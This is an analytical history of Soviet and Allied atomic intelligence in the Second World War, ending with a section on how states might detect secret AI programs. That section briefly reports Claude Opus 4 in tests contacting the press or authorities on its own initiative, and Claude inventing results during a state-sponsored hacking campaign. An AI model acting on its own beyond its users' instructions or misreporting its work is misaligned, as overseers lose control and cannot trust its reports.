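Soviet intelligence had been looking for this information since the autumn of 1940, according to *The role of intelligence in the creation of the first samples* (Zhang, 2023), a study based on published Soviet documents. Early in 1941 an agent called "Viktor" reported on American work with uranium-235 and added that the problem was real. Little was worth stealing at that stage, because Soviet physicists were doing much the same work.

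Two services received much better reports between July and early October 1941. The GRU, military intelligence, learned that Britain had set up a special group on uranium bombs, that Canada planned to make them on an industrial scale later, and that Germany had begun research. The NKVD, Beria's secret police, obtained the substance of the British uranium committee's discussions, including estimates of the critical mass and the force of the explosion, and a decision to start at once on a British plant.

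The NKVD's source was "almost certainly" John Cairncross, according to The New York Review of Books. He was a British civil servant and one of the Cambridge Five, a group of Soviet agents who had mostly met as students. By October the MAUD report itself was in Moscow.

The decision he reported was real, but Britain did not build the plant during the war and instead sent its scientists to join the American project. An analyst in Moscow who treated the report as a forecast would have looked for the plant in Britain rather than the United States.

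Klaus Fuchs, who was working for Rudolf Peierls in Birmingham, contacted the GRU in the second half of 1941. He knew the physics at first hand, whereas Cairncross saw official papers. According to Zhang, Fuchs warned late that year that the Americans had started an atomic project and that the Germans might have one too, and this finally made Beria take the subject seriously. That may be right, but Fuchs was reporting to the GRU rather than Beria's NKVD, and the two services shared very little.

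Other reports were much more garbled by the time they reached Moscow. In *Yellow Notebook #1*, his notes from Soviet intelligence files, Vassiliev (2008) copied out a cable of 24 November 1941 about three professors in London, all described as American, who had invented an enormously powerful explosive. They were supposedly trying to adjust its force so that the aircraft dropping it could get more than 200 miles away. The story came from a doctor, who had heard it from a friend said to be the chief assistant of one of the professors, the chemist Harold Urey. The other two professors were British. But Urey had gone to Britain to discuss uranium, so the cable was right about the main point even though it got most of the details wrong.

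### Why Beria did not act

After the London reports arrived, an NKVD officer named Kravchenko proposed to Beria that agents collect more material and check it, and that the State Defense Committee set up a commission of leading nuclear scientists to consider military uses, but Beria acted on neither proposal.

Historians give several reasons. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and a bomb that might exist in three years was not an urgent problem. David Holloway, in his interview with the Atomic Heritage Foundation, adds that Beria seems to have suspected the Cambridge spies because their information was too good. According to Cook's *Radioactive Leak*, Beria thought the British might be luring the Soviet Union into a costly scientific dead end. Zhang says Beria feared a quarrel with Britain, which had just become an ally. Beria could have had this fear even if he believed the reports.

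His suspicion was understandable, since intelligence services do plant false documents, and a country fighting for survival could have wasted a great deal on a bomb that didn't work. But Soviet leaders had become too ready to suspect deception. In June 1941 a source in the German air ministry had accurately warned of the German invasion, and Stalin had dismissed him as a "disinformer". Holloway's *Stalin and Intelligence* acknowledges that the reports Stalin received before the invasion did not all agree. In 1943 Moscow went further and told its London officers that the Cambridge Five were British plants. One reason was that the five had reported hardly any British agents in the Soviet Union. Britain had very few there, but Moscow could not believe it.

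An example with invented numbers shows how much Beria's suspicion could have weakened Cairncross's report as evidence. Suppose Beria put the chance of a serious British program at 30 percent before seeing the report, and thought a real program had a 50 percent chance of producing a report like it. If he thought he had only a 5 percent chance of receiving such a report when there was no program, the likelihood ratio was 10, and his estimate should have risen to 81 percent. If fear of deception led him to put that chance at 25 percent, the ratio was only 2, and his estimate should have risen to 46 percent.

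He could have reduced the doubt in two ways. One was to compare the NKVD's sources with the GRU's. To deceive both services, Britain would have had to pass matching stories to the NKVD through a civil servant and to the GRU through a physicist. Zhang finds that nearly all the material stayed inside the service that had collected it, so nobody could make that comparison properly.

The other check was to ask a physicist. The MAUD report put the uranium needed for a bomb at 25 pounds, or about 11 kilograms, close to the 10 kilograms that Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton had calculated. Both results drew on Peierls's published method, but the match would still have made it hard to believe that the British had made up the bomb to waste Soviet money.

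The GRU consulted scientists, but badly. Starting in May 1942, it wrote to the Academy of Sciences to ask whether foreign work on nuclear weapons was genuine and had any practical basis. The Academy replied that it thought military use unlikely during the war and that it had no information about nuclear physics abroad, although the two intelligence services had that information in their files.

### Which evidence moved Stalin?

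The popular accounts credit either the spies or Georgy Flerov, the physicist who noticed the missing papers. The dates help to decide between them.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September–October 1941 | The London reports reach Moscow, and Beria shelves the proposal for a commission |
| March 1942 | Beria's staff draft a report to Stalin on foreign atomic work |
| Spring 1942 | Flerov writes his letters, and Sergei Kaftanov, the State Defense Committee's science official, receives a captured German notebook |
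| 27 September 1942 | Kaftanov and the physicist Abram Ioffe submit a draft order to Stalin |
| 28 September 1942 | Stalin signs the order restarting uranium research |
| 6 October 1942 | Beria sends his report to Stalin |
| 27 November 1942 | Igor Kurchatov sees the stolen papers and writes his first analysis |

Beria's report, the obvious way for the spies' findings to reach Stalin, went out eight days after Stalin signed the order. The catalogue of Russia's Presidential Library also dates the report to 6 October. *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, a review of Holloway's history, argues instead that Beria first alerted Stalin in early 1942. That claim may rest on the assumption that Beria sent the March draft when he wrote it. Like the dates, the order's distribution list suggests that Beria did not prompt the order. The State Defense Committee sent full copies to Vyacheslav Molotov,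 Stalin's deputy on the committee, and to Kaftanov, Ioffe and two other officials, but not to Beria.

Holloway's account fits these documents well. In his account, the MAUD report, the spies' best, reached Moscow but did not start the project, because nobody used it. News of German work then reached Stalin by another route, and Ioffe drafted the order.

Russian writers tend to give intelligence a larger role. Kovalchuk and colleagues write that the leadership heeded the opinions of scientists, "supported by intelligence". They also quote Sergei Naryshkin, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, who says spies kept the country's leaders regularly informed for several years. That may be true of the later war years, but it doesn't fit 1942, and Naryshkin has an obvious interest in saying so. Evgeny Artemov (2020), a historian in Yekaterinburg, is more careful. In *The Components of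 the Soviet Atomic Project's Success*, he says the spies' information was important when the project was choosing its methods.

Zhang takes a middle position: he thinks the project would have started much later without Kaftanov and Molotov, and that both acted partly on intelligence. Kaftanov had the German notebook, which came from the army. The evidence about Molotov is weaker. The espionage chief Leonid Kvasnikov remembered that Molotov met Ioffe and another physicist that autumn and showed them a draft report intended for the British government. Zhang infers from this that the NKVD had been briefing Molotov.

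Based on the documents, Kaftanov and the scientists, including Flerov, are therefore more likely than the London spies to have been the immediate cause of the order. Beria or Molotov may also have told Stalin about the London reports in conversation, but archives are unlikely to show whether they did.

### What the stolen papers changed

The spies' material had much more influence once a physicist could read it. In October 1942 Stalin and Molotov approved a report from Beria, and their approval allowed the material to be shared outside the intelligence services. On 27 November Molotov gave it to the physicist Kurchatov, who wrote an analysis the same day. Kurchatov concluded that Soviet uranium research was behind British and American work in every respect and that the Soviet Union should expand its research widely.

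In March 1943 he wrote two longer assessments. He had learned from the intelligence papers of the plutonium route to a bomb, which would spare Soviet industry from separating isotopes. He also considered whether the British had invented the material to mislead Soviet science, and judged from its content that they had not. Beria could have ordered this check in October 1941.

Kurchatov then told the intelligence services what to look for, such as American methods of making uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants use. He could not tell most of his colleagues where his answers came from. Some assumed another secret Soviet group was working on the same problems, and others credited him with remarkable intuition.

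All this information still did not lead to a Soviet crash program. In September 1944 Kurchatov told Beria that he had spent a month studying about 3,000 pages of new foreign material. He said it showed a concentration of scientists and engineers "unprecedented in the history of world science", while the Soviet effort remained "completely unsatisfactory". He had in effect detected the American crash program. An archive note on his letter describes the Soviet program at that time as small-scale. Beria took charge of it that December, but in May 1945 he and Kurchatov asked for only about 400 more people.

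By July 1945 Soviet agents had reported that the Americans would test a plutonium bomb around July 10, with an expected force of 5 kilotons. The test took place on July 16, and the explosion was about four times as powerful as expected. Holloway has found no evidence that Soviet intelligence knew of the plan to use the bomb on Japan. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin turned the Soviet atomic project into a crash program, and by 1951 it involved more than 600,000 people, about a third of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe.

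Stalin knew a good deal about the American bomb for at least two years before he gave his own project top priority. He may have been unable to spare the resources during the war, or he may not have grasped what the bomb would do until it destroyed Hiroshima. Holloway's account supports both explanations. A rival's failure to respond is therefore poor evidence that it doesn't know about a program.

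Documents about the spies need to be read as carefully as the spies' own reports. In Merkulov (1944), *Letter from Boris Merkulov (USSR People's Commissar for State Security)*, the security chief tells Beria that Robert Oppenheimer informed Moscow in 1942 that the American work had begun. The text comes from a book by Jerrold and Leona Schecter, and historians who have worked through the Soviet files generally reject the claim that Oppenheimer was a spy. Better-attested notes, in the Wilson Center's *Yellow Notebook #1*, show that Moscow assessed its American sources quite soberly. In a cable of April 1942, it judged a chemist's account of American work on uranium-235 to be accurate but exaggerated about what the Americans had achieved. Moscow was probably right, since the Americans had built very little by then. But they had already adopted an all-out effort, which a report on their achievements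 could not reveal.

### Paul Rosbaud

Britain also had a source inside Germany's scientific community. Paul Rosbaud, an Austrian metallurgist, was an adviser to Springer, the main German scientific publisher, and knew most of the leading physicists. In December 1938 he helped rush into print Otto Hahn's report of the experiment that revealed fission. He sent his Jewish wife and their daughter to England but stayed in Berlin.

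Rosbaud helped the British during the war. His contact was Eric Welsh, the officer who later tried to contaminate the Bitterfeld calcium. Norwegians who had studied in Germany helped carry Rosbaud's messages. R. V. Jones, the wartime scientific adviser to MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, vouched for Rosbaud's importance. Rosbaud moved to England soon after the war.

What Rosbaud reported, and when, is much less certain. Most of the detail comes from Arnold Kramish's biography *The Griffin* (1986), which relies heavily on the memories of people who had known him. Kramish linked Rosbaud to the Oslo Report, a package of German weapons secrets that reached the British embassy in Norway in 1939. In 1989 Jones revealed that a Siemens engineer, Hans Ferdinand Mayer, had written it. MI6 has never released Rosbaud's file, and a relative who asked a British tribunal to order its release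 lost the case. So nobody outside MI6 can check the frequent claim that he kept London informed that Germany had no crash program.

One surviving story suggests how close Rosbaud was to the German project. Samuel Goudsmit, who led the Alsos mission's scientists, wrote that in February 1945 Rosbaud asked Walther Gerlach, the project's head, whether he had considered that American, British or Russian scientists might know more than he did. Wellerstein isn't sure the conversation took place. If it did, Rosbaud took a serious risk, because his question might have led Gerlach to find out whether they did know more.

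### What German intelligence learned

Someone in Germany was asking about American work at about that time. On 9 February 1945 J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, sent a memo to Harry Hopkins, one of Roosevelt's closest aides. The FBI was running a radio station that the Germans believed belonged to a free German agent, and Berlin had sent it some questions. They asked:

- where the Americans were making heavy water, how much, by what method and for whom
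- which laboratories worked with large quantities of uranium, whether they had had accidents, and how they protected people from neutrons
- whether the Americans were making rods, tubes or plates of uranium metal, and what they coated them with

Wellerstein points out that someone trying to build a reactor would ask these questions. None of them concerned enrichment, though Oak Ridge had tens of thousands of workers, or graphite, though large graphite reactors were already running at Hanford. The Americans could learn more about the German project from the questions than the Germans could have learned from any answer, since a country close to a bomb would hardly have been asking how to coat uranium rods.

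Wellerstein wonders whether Gerlach sent the questions after his talk with Rosbaud. The timing makes this unlikely. If the talk took place in February, the questions would have had to pass through German intelligence, reach the radio station and appear in Hoover's memo within nine days.

The Germans had picked up a few facts. According to Goudsmit, they sent three people to the United States in 1939 to learn about uranium research, before there was much to find. At Farm Hall, Werner Heisenberg recalled an informant in Switzerland who reported on what Paul Scherrer, a Zurich physicist, was discussing in his lectures. Scherrer was himself passing information to the Americans. The informant once reported that the Americans had built a new heavy-water plant. They had built several, but only as a backup to graphite. The news may have suggested to German physicists, who were relying on heavy water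 for their own reactor, that the Americans were following the same path.

Heisenberg also told his colleagues that an official had asked him in 1944 about a rumor that the Americans would drop an atomic bomb on Dresden. In one telling he had answered that it was impossible, and in another that it was "absolutely possible". Plokhy writes in *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* that German physicists, Heisenberg most of all, worried increasingly about an American bomb. That may well be true, but the surviving evidence doesn't show that they knew anything specific.

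General Groves had tried to keep it that way in June 1944 by planting a message that described only a little academic work by unimportant people. There is no evidence that Berlin believed it. Whoever wrote the February questions assumed that American laboratories had large quantities of uranium, so they had either not seen the message or not believed it. But the FBI controlled the radio station, so any reply to the questions would also have been planted.

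Erich Gimpel, one of two agents whom a German submarine landed in Maine in November 1944, later claimed in a ghostwritten memoir that his mission was to discover atomic secrets. David Kahn, a historian of German intelligence, found nothing to support this in Gimpel's statement to the FBI or in the postwar interrogations of his superiors.

### What a source has to be close enough to see

A decision to start a crash program may at first exist only in a few conversations and a signed order. Months pass before anyone buys calcium or pours concrete, and until then outsiders can learn of the decision only from someone who was told of it, or from that person's documents or intercepted messages. A well-placed source can also reveal whether a country is only doing research or has started a crash program. Journals and lecture lists were poor evidence of that difference.

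Few sources are in a position to know that a crash program has been ordered. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected on 5 September 1945, 16 days after Stalin ordered his crash program, but knew nothing of the order. The papers he brought showed that the GRU was stealing atomic secrets in Canada. Its agent "Alek", the British physicist Alan Nunn May, had handed over 162 micrograms of uranium-233, an isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. But Soviet agents had been seeking atomic secrets since 1940, when there was no Soviet bomb project, so the theft was about as likely with a crash program as without one.

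A source's report can also go out of date quickly, as a report on Roosevelt's October 1941 instruction would have. A source who is arrested or loses his job usually stops reporting without explanation, so his handlers have to guess whether anything else has changed.

### Insiders at AI companies

AI companies leak a lot, but mostly about products and technology. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. While setting up a company in China, he had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and the software that runs them. Those pages could help a rival build a large cluster, but they wouldn't show whether the American government had ordered Google to do anything.

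Companies also leak by accident. In March 2026 *Fortune* found that Anthropic had left a draft announcement of an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, where anyone could search for it. Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model and officially announced it about two weeks later, so the leak, though accurate, gave outsiders very little warning.

Resignations are easier to notice than to interpret. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left in February 2026 with a public letter warning that the world was "in peril". He named AI among several dangers but revealed no secret project. Researchers also leave over pay, tiredness or disagreement about products, so one worried letter is only weak evidence of a crash program. Several resignations from the same team would be stronger evidence, especially if people who usually speak freely all refused to say what they had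 been working on.

Whistleblower laws may encourage staff to report dangers, but they would do little to help a foreign rival detect a crash program. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, was meant to protect employees who go to regulators or Congress. If the project were secret government work, those officials might already know about it, and an employee who told a journalist could go to prison.

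Companies are also limiting what each employee knows. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had tightened its security against foreign spying. While it was developing one earlier model, staff had to check before discussing the project in shared office space that a colleague was in the same "tent", the group cleared for it. Groves had used the same method. Most workers at Oak Ridge did not know what they were making, so a foreign agent who recruited one at random would have learned little about the bomb.

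An AI system might itself become a source. In tests that Anthropic described in May 2025, its Claude Opus 4 model sometimes tried to contact the press or the authorities when it found evidence of serious wrongdoing. The test settings were artificial, and the model had access to email and instructions to act boldly. A government running a secret project would probably train its models not to do this or block them from doing it, but it would have to treat them, like its staff, as a security risk.

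China is harder to watch from inside. Between 2010 and 2012 it broke up much of the CIA's network there and killed or imprisoned more than a dozen sources, according to the *New York Times*. In May 2025 the CIA published videos in Mandarin inviting Chinese officials to make contact. Even an agency with good sources would probably need such appeals, so the videos don't show how many sources the CIA has. If it has few, a lack of reports about a Chinese crash program is very weak evidence that none exists.

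### Breaking into networks

A state can sometimes obtain an insider's documents without recruiting the insider. In 2024 the *New York Times* reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and read employees' discussions of the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. But the discussions could be more useful than the models for detecting a crash program, because staff who suddenly had to move to a secret project would probably complain about it to each other.

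In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations, including large technology companies and government agencies, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 percent of the work. Claude had also invented some results, claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as secret discoveries. An agency that automates its spying will have to check for false reports produced by its own AI as well as disinformation planted by a rival.

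Unlike a single informant, network intrusion can produce records from many people who did not know that anyone else would read them, and a planted story would have to agree with all those records. But the most sensitive decisions may never enter an ordinary company network, and a state that discovers an intruder can plant false documents.

### Will AI make spies more useful?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that major powers could use espionage to learn about a rival's AI project and then threaten to sabotage it. The strategy works only if a government notices the project in time. The Soviet record supports their optimism about stealing information, but gives much less support to their hope that a government will understand what it has stolen and act on it quickly.

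Intelligence chiefs generally expect human sources to keep their value. Richard Moore, then the head of MI6, argued in 2023 that they would become more important as AI spread, because a human agent can raise questions nobody had thought to ask and may influence a decision. His successor, Blaise Metreweli, said in December 2025 that officers must be as comfortable with computer code as with human sources. Both were speaking for an agency that recruits people, but their argument fits crash programs well, because software that searches documents cannot find a decision nobody wrote down.

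Running such sources is becoming more dangerous. In June 2025 the US Justice Department's inspector general reported that in 2018 a hacker working for a Mexican drug cartel used phone data and Mexico City's street cameras to follow an FBI official and identify the people he met. The cartel intimidated some of them and killed others. A government with better AI and its own cameras could do this on a far larger scale. If it also restricts foreign travel by its leading researchers, as China reportedly does, foreign intelligence officers have fewer chances to meet them abroad.

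AI may also reduce the number of people who know about a project. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that a small group could use AI to do work that now requires many people, any of whom might refuse or talk. Suppose each insider has a 1 percent chance per year of telling a journalist or a foreign agent. The chance that at least one of them talks within a year is nearly 100 percent with 1,000 insiders, 63 percent with 100, and 18 percent with 20. This assumes that insiders decide independently, and good vetting would lower the chance for all of them. But each of the remaining 20 would probably know much more about the whole project than a typical worker at Oak Ridge did, so a rival would learn more by recruiting one.

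AI could help agencies avoid the Soviet mistake of 1941. A model with access to both services' files could have compared the two sets of London reports and checked the critical-mass calculation in minutes. No one else would have had to learn the secret, but someone like Beria would still have had to trust the answer.

AI could also make planted evidence much easier to produce. A rival can now generate thousands of pages of plausible internal messages, including the jokes and complaints. If that raised the chance of receiving a convincing report when no program exists from 5 percent to 25 percent, it would weaken the report exactly as much as Beria's suspicion did in the earlier example. A physicist could test the MAUD report by redoing its calculations, but a stolen memo recording a decision to build AGI contains nothing comparable to test. An analyst would have to look for effects the decision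 should have had, such as researchers changing teams or a company using chips it had planned to rent out.

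## How the Allies judged the German bomb project, 1939 to 1944

Analysts rarely get one decisive report, so they usually have to build an estimate from many weak signs. The British and Americans did this for the German bomb project from 1939 to 1944 and came to different conclusions. In 1942 leading American scientists thought Germany was probably ahead of them and might have a bomb within a year. British scientific intelligence came to believe, correctly, that Germany had no large project, but could never prove it.

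### What the Allies knew about Germany

German chemists had discovered fission in Berlin in December 1938, so Germany seemed to have a head start. In June 1939 the physicist Siegfried Flügge published an article in a leading German science journal on whether nuclear energy could be exploited on a technical scale, and in August he wrote a popular version for a newspaper. Houghton counts both articles among the reasons for American alarm. They were poor evidence of a secret weapons program, however, because a government running one would probably have blocked their publication.

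Germany also had uranium. It gained one of Europe's main uranium mines, at Joachimsthal, when it took over Czech territory. According to Preston, a meeting of officials and scientists in Berlin on 29 April 1939 led to a ban on exporting uranium compounds. That August, Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted by Leo Szilard, telling President Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling Czech uranium. In 1940 the German army overran Belgium, where a mining company had stored ore from its very rich mine in the Congo. The Allies assumed that Germany had captured hundreds or even thousands of tons of this ore.

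Peter Debye, a Dutch physicist, brought more worrying news when he reached the United States in January 1940. He had directed the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin until the authorities forced him out. They had kept the work there secret from him, but he had noticed that practically everyone in Germany who knew about atomic physics or isotope separation went in and out of the building.

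In the summer of 1939 Werner Heisenberg toured American universities, and at nearly every stop old friends urged him to stay, but he refused. Most of them concluded he was a patriot who would do whatever his country needed in the coming war, and they feared this would include building a bomb.

All of this was true or nearly true, but it mostly concerned what Germany could do. Research alone would explain each item.

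| What the Allies knew | Why it worried them | How research alone would explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Chemists in Berlin discovered fission | Germany had started first | They published the discovery, and other countries were soon studying it too |
| Germany stopped exporting uranium | It seemed to be saving uranium for bombs | A ban costs little, and research also needs uranium |
| Germany captured Belgian ore | It had enough uranium for a large program | The ore came with the conquest of Belgium |
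| Germany wanted more heavy water from Norway | A reactor can make plutonium | Physicists needed heavy water for reactor experiments |
| Heisenberg went home | He could lead a bomb project | He was a patriot and had a career there |

Together, these facts were good evidence of uranium research but much weaker evidence of a crash program.

### Heavy water from Norway

Of the clues available to the Allies, heavy water was the most similar to the calcium that later revealed the Soviet reactors. Heavy water is water whose hydrogen atoms each carry an extra neutron. A bomb doesn't contain any, but a reactor can use it as a moderator, which slows neutrons so that they are more likely to split uranium-235. Ordinary water also slows neutrons, but it absorbs too many of them for a reactor to run on natural uranium.

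In 1940 Germany captured the only plant in Europe that made heavy water in quantity, Norsk Hydro's at Vemork in Norway. The British learned that the Germans were trying to increase the plant's output. In December 1941 the chemist Harold Urey returned from Britain and reported that Germany was also making "heavy paraffin" from Norwegian heavy hydrogen. Arthur Compton, who would soon lead the American reactor work in Chicago, concluded that the paraffin could only be for a reactor. He was right, but a reactor could be used for research, for power or for making plutonium.

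The quantity of heavy water was more informative. Houghton gives Vemork's estimated output as 120 kilograms a month. At that rate, the plant would have needed more than four years to make the 6 or so tons held by the first American heavy-water reactor, which started in 1944. Even then, a reactor of that kind, running at 300 kilowatts, would produce only about 100 grams of plutonium a year, a sixtieth of what the Nagasaki bomb contained. Vemork's output therefore suited experiments much better than a crash program, but the Allies could not be sure that Germany had no other plant.

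The destinations of the heavy water also suggested research rather than a full-scale reactor. According to Watson (2018) in *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed*, a senior Norwegian at Vemork had told the British by the summer of 1942 that the heavy water was going to only two addresses, the physics institute in Berlin and a factory in Leipzig. A full-scale reactor would have required all of it in one place.

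The Allies attacked the plant anyway. In November 1942 gliders carrying a British raiding force crashed in Norway, and the Germans executed the survivors. On the night of 27 February 1943 Norwegian commandos got in through a cable duct and blew up the 18 cells that concentrated the heavy water, destroying about half a ton of it. The British first estimated that the plant would be out of action for two years and a day later cut this to one, but the Germans had repaired it by April.

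On 16 November 1943, at General Groves's urging, about 140 American bombers attacked the heavy-water plant. They left much of it standing but destroyed its power station, and the Germans decided to move production to Germany. On 20 February 1944 a Norwegian saboteur sank the ferry carrying the remaining heavy water across a lake. Houghton puts the number of people drowned at 26, though other counts are lower. Most of the dead were Norwegian civilians.

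Germany could also have learned something about the Allies from these attacks. After the commando raid, a Swedish newspaper guessed that heavy water had been the target and reported that European and American scientists were working on a secret weapon. On 4 April 1943 the *New York Times* ran a similar story under the headline "Nazi 'Heavy Water' Looms as Weapon". Urey wrote to editors insisting that heavy water had no military use, and Groves persuaded the *Times* to drop the subject. When the bombers attacked Vemork that November, others struck sites across northern and western Europe to hide which target mattered.

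### American estimates in 1942

Most of these facts were at least a year old by the summer of 1942, when American fear of a German bomb rose sharply. Houghton argues that the Americans had learned how feasible a bomb was and reasoned that if they could build one, the Germans could too. The previous winter and spring, they had made progress in separating uranium-235, lowered their estimate of the amount a bomb would need, and raised their estimate of its force from 600 to 2,000 tons of TNT.

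This reasoning was partly sound. Knowing that a bomb was feasible gave reason to think that a serious German program was more likely to succeed, and that Germany was somewhat more likely to start one. But it was not evidence that Germany had started one, and the American estimates of that June assumed that it had.

The physicist Eugene Wigner estimated from what he knew of the American program that Germany could have enough material for at least one bomb by the summer of 1943. Urey thought it unsafe to assume that the Germans were less efficient than the Americans. Since the Germans had started a year earlier and an American separation plant was two years away, he reasoned that a German one might be running in one year. Compton told Vannevar Bush that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew about plutonium, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943".

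None of the three had any reliable measurement of German progress. They took the American timetable and subtracted a supposed German lead. But a year's lead in laboratory research would not have put Germany a year ahead in building factories, and it had no such factories. Compton didn't see how the Americans could catch up unless the Germans had overlooked something or Allied attacks delayed them. That same month the German authorities were choosing not to launch an industrial effort.

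In July 1942 Bush began seeking direct evidence of a German bomb plant by looking for the things it would probably need, such as cooling water and a great deal of electricity. By September he had given up. Germany had expanded many power stations, but none by enough to suggest such a plant. Since a plant could also have drawn on the existing grid, Bush's staff concluded that they could not find one this way.

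The Allies probably gave too little weight to their failure to find a conspicuous new power supply in Germany. Germany was more likely to build one if it had a large bomb plant, so not finding one should have lowered their estimate of the chance of a crash program. It should have done so only a little, because even a real crash program might not have reached the stage of needing one by 1942. In December of that year, Bush still thought Germany might be ahead.

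### What the British concluded

The British had better evidence against a crash program. Rudolf Peierls's search of lecture lists had found most German physicists at their usual posts. According to Watson, R. V. Jones of MI6 noticed that papers on fission were appearing again in the German journals that reached London through Sweden and Switzerland. Their dates showed that the physicists had done the work in 1940 or 1941 but submitted it only between February and April 1942. Jones concluded that Germany had kept the work secret while it considered a bomb, then decided that a bomb was impracticable and let the physicists claim credit for their results.

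This was Georgy Flerov's argument in reverse, and in one way stronger. Flerov had only a gap in publications, which can begin for many reasons. Jones could see when the work was done and when the authors were free to submit it, so he could roughly date the change in policy. Germany might have released the papers to deceive the Allies, but that would have meant giving them real results.

Watson adds that three German physicists who visited Vemork in the summer of 1942 told the Norwegian resistance that Germany wasn't working on a bomb. Paul Rosbaud, the science editor in Berlin, reportedly sent the same message after hearing what Heisenberg and others had told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that June. The visitors could have been lying, and Rosbaud's file is still secret, so the journals are better evidence than either story.

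The lack of nuclear news from the codebreakers was also informative. Charles Frank, who worked in British scientific intelligence, says in AIP's *Charles Frank describes keeping track of nuclear work being done in Germany* that he spoke almost daily to his section's contact at Bletchley Park, where the British read German radio messages. Those messages had revealed a good deal about rockets, submarines and new aircraft, but virtually nothing in them was explicitly nuclear. Frank reasoned that a project close to building bombs would probably have used radio and had its own code. The British could not read every German code, but they knew roughly what the unread ones were for.

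Frank knew this argument had an obvious gap, because Germany might have banned all radio messages about a bomb. His section could therefore never say for certain that the Germans weren't working on one, only that "It looks to us on all the evidence available that they're not."

| Date | Source | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| June 1942 | Wigner | Enough material for at least one German bomb by the summer of 1943 |
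| June 1942 | Compton | German bombs possible in 1943 |
| June 1942 | Urey | A German separation plant possible by the summer of 1943 |
| December 1942 | Bush | Germany might be six months to a year ahead |
| By 1943–44 | British scientific intelligence | Probably no large German project |
| 1944 | Edoardo Amaldi and Gian Carlo Wick | At least ten years to a German bomb |

American intelligence officers questioned the Italian physicists Amaldi and Wick in Italy. According to the Nuclear Museum, the two said they had done no atomic research for Germany, so their view of the German project was an informed guess.

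### What Britain told the Americans

Watson argues that Britain knew by mid-1942 that there would be no German bomb, and that it let the Americans "work on in the dark" until the very end of 1943. He thinks sharing the news might have prevented the atomic bomb.

He may be right that Britain held back its overall judgment. The two countries had fallen out over nuclear research in 1942, and intelligence services rarely like to reveal their sources. Watson adds that some in London feared the news would weaken Allied resolve. But Britain did share some intelligence with the Americans. The report about heavy paraffin had come from British sources in December 1941. In April 1943 London cabled its estimates of the damage at Vemork to British staff in Washington, and copies are in the Manhattan Project's files.

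Britain and the United States began sharing intelligence on the German project regularly in January 1944, five months after Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to resume nuclear cooperation. Groves's intelligence officers Robert Furman and Horace Calvert met Eric Welsh of MI6 and the head of the British atomic office in London, and Calvert got a desk in that office. The British could now share several years of work on German journals, lecture lists and raw materials. They had also traced the captured ore to a Belgian refinery.

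Houghton writes that Groves took what intelligence he could from the British and sent back only as much as he had to. Without telling the British, the Americans planned the Alsos mission, which was to follow the Allied armies and look for German nuclear work. The British still went on helping. According to Big Think, Jones told Samuel Goudsmit of Alsos about the move of Heisenberg's laboratory to Hechingen before the Americans confirmed it in late 1944.

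The word "knew" is the weakest part of Watson's case. If the British government had been certain in mid-1942, it would have had little reason to send men to attack Vemork that November. Frank, who was there, remembered a judgment that fell short of proof. Watson also writes that the United States had not yet launched its bomb program that summer, but Roosevelt had adopted an all-out effort by March. The news could have stopped or slowed that effort, but it came too late to keep it from starting.

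### When a small chance is enough

Like Roosevelt in 1939, Groves was willing to act without believing that a German bomb was likely. The Nuclear Museum quotes him as saying that "unless and until we had positive knowledge to the contrary", the Americans had to assume that Germany's best scientists were working on a bomb with the full support of their government and industry, and he thought any other assumption dangerous.

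There is a simple rule for deciding when a precaution of this kind is worthwhile:

**Act when p × L > C**

Here *p* is the probability that the rival program exists, *L* is the loss that acting would prevent if the program exists, and *C* is the cost of acting. Groves is not known to have used such a formula, but it captures the sensible part of his position.

Suppose a German bomb would have cost the Allies the equivalent of $100 billion, and an Allied bomb would have prevented half of that loss. Then *L* is $50 billion. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, so it was worth starting if the probability of a German program was above 2/50, or 4 percent.

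Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a German crash program at 30 percent, then learns that British codebreakers have found no sign of one. If such a program had a 20 percent chance of leaving no trace in the messages they could read, and they were nearly certain to find nothing if there was no program, the estimate falls to about 8 percent. The analyst should then say that Germany probably has no crash program. But 8 percent is still twice the threshold, so Groves should continue. The British estimate was therefore compatible with the American policy.

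Watson's argument needs stronger evidence than that. If the analyst also accepts Jones's reading of the journals, and thinks such papers were four times as likely to appear without a program as with one, the estimate falls to about 2 percent, and fear of Germany would no longer justify the project.

The threshold also depends on timing. Once the Americans had spent half the money, finishing the bomb would cost only another $1 billion, and the threshold would fall to 2 percent. News that would have justified stopping in 1942 might therefore not have justified it at the end of 1943. By then the United States also had other reasons to want a bomb, including the war with Japan.

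The same rule explains why governments take precautions against very unlikely dangers when the precautions cost little compared with the loss they might prevent. Some American officers carried Geiger counters during the Normandy landings in June 1944 in case Germany had spread radioactive material on the beaches.

But the rule is easy to abuse. A large enough *L* can justify almost anything, and people tend to leave some downsides out of *C*. Attacking Vemork, for example, risked showing Germany that the Allies cared about heavy water. Preston argues that the mistaken belief in a German bomb led to the bombing of Japan and the Cold War. This blames too much on one error, since Stalin might have wanted a bomb anyway, but the calculation should have included the danger of an arms race.

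### How a precaution became a belief

It is possible to act on an 8 percent chance without believing that the chance is higher, but this is hard in practice, especially when thousands of people are working in secret because of a threat that nobody can measure.

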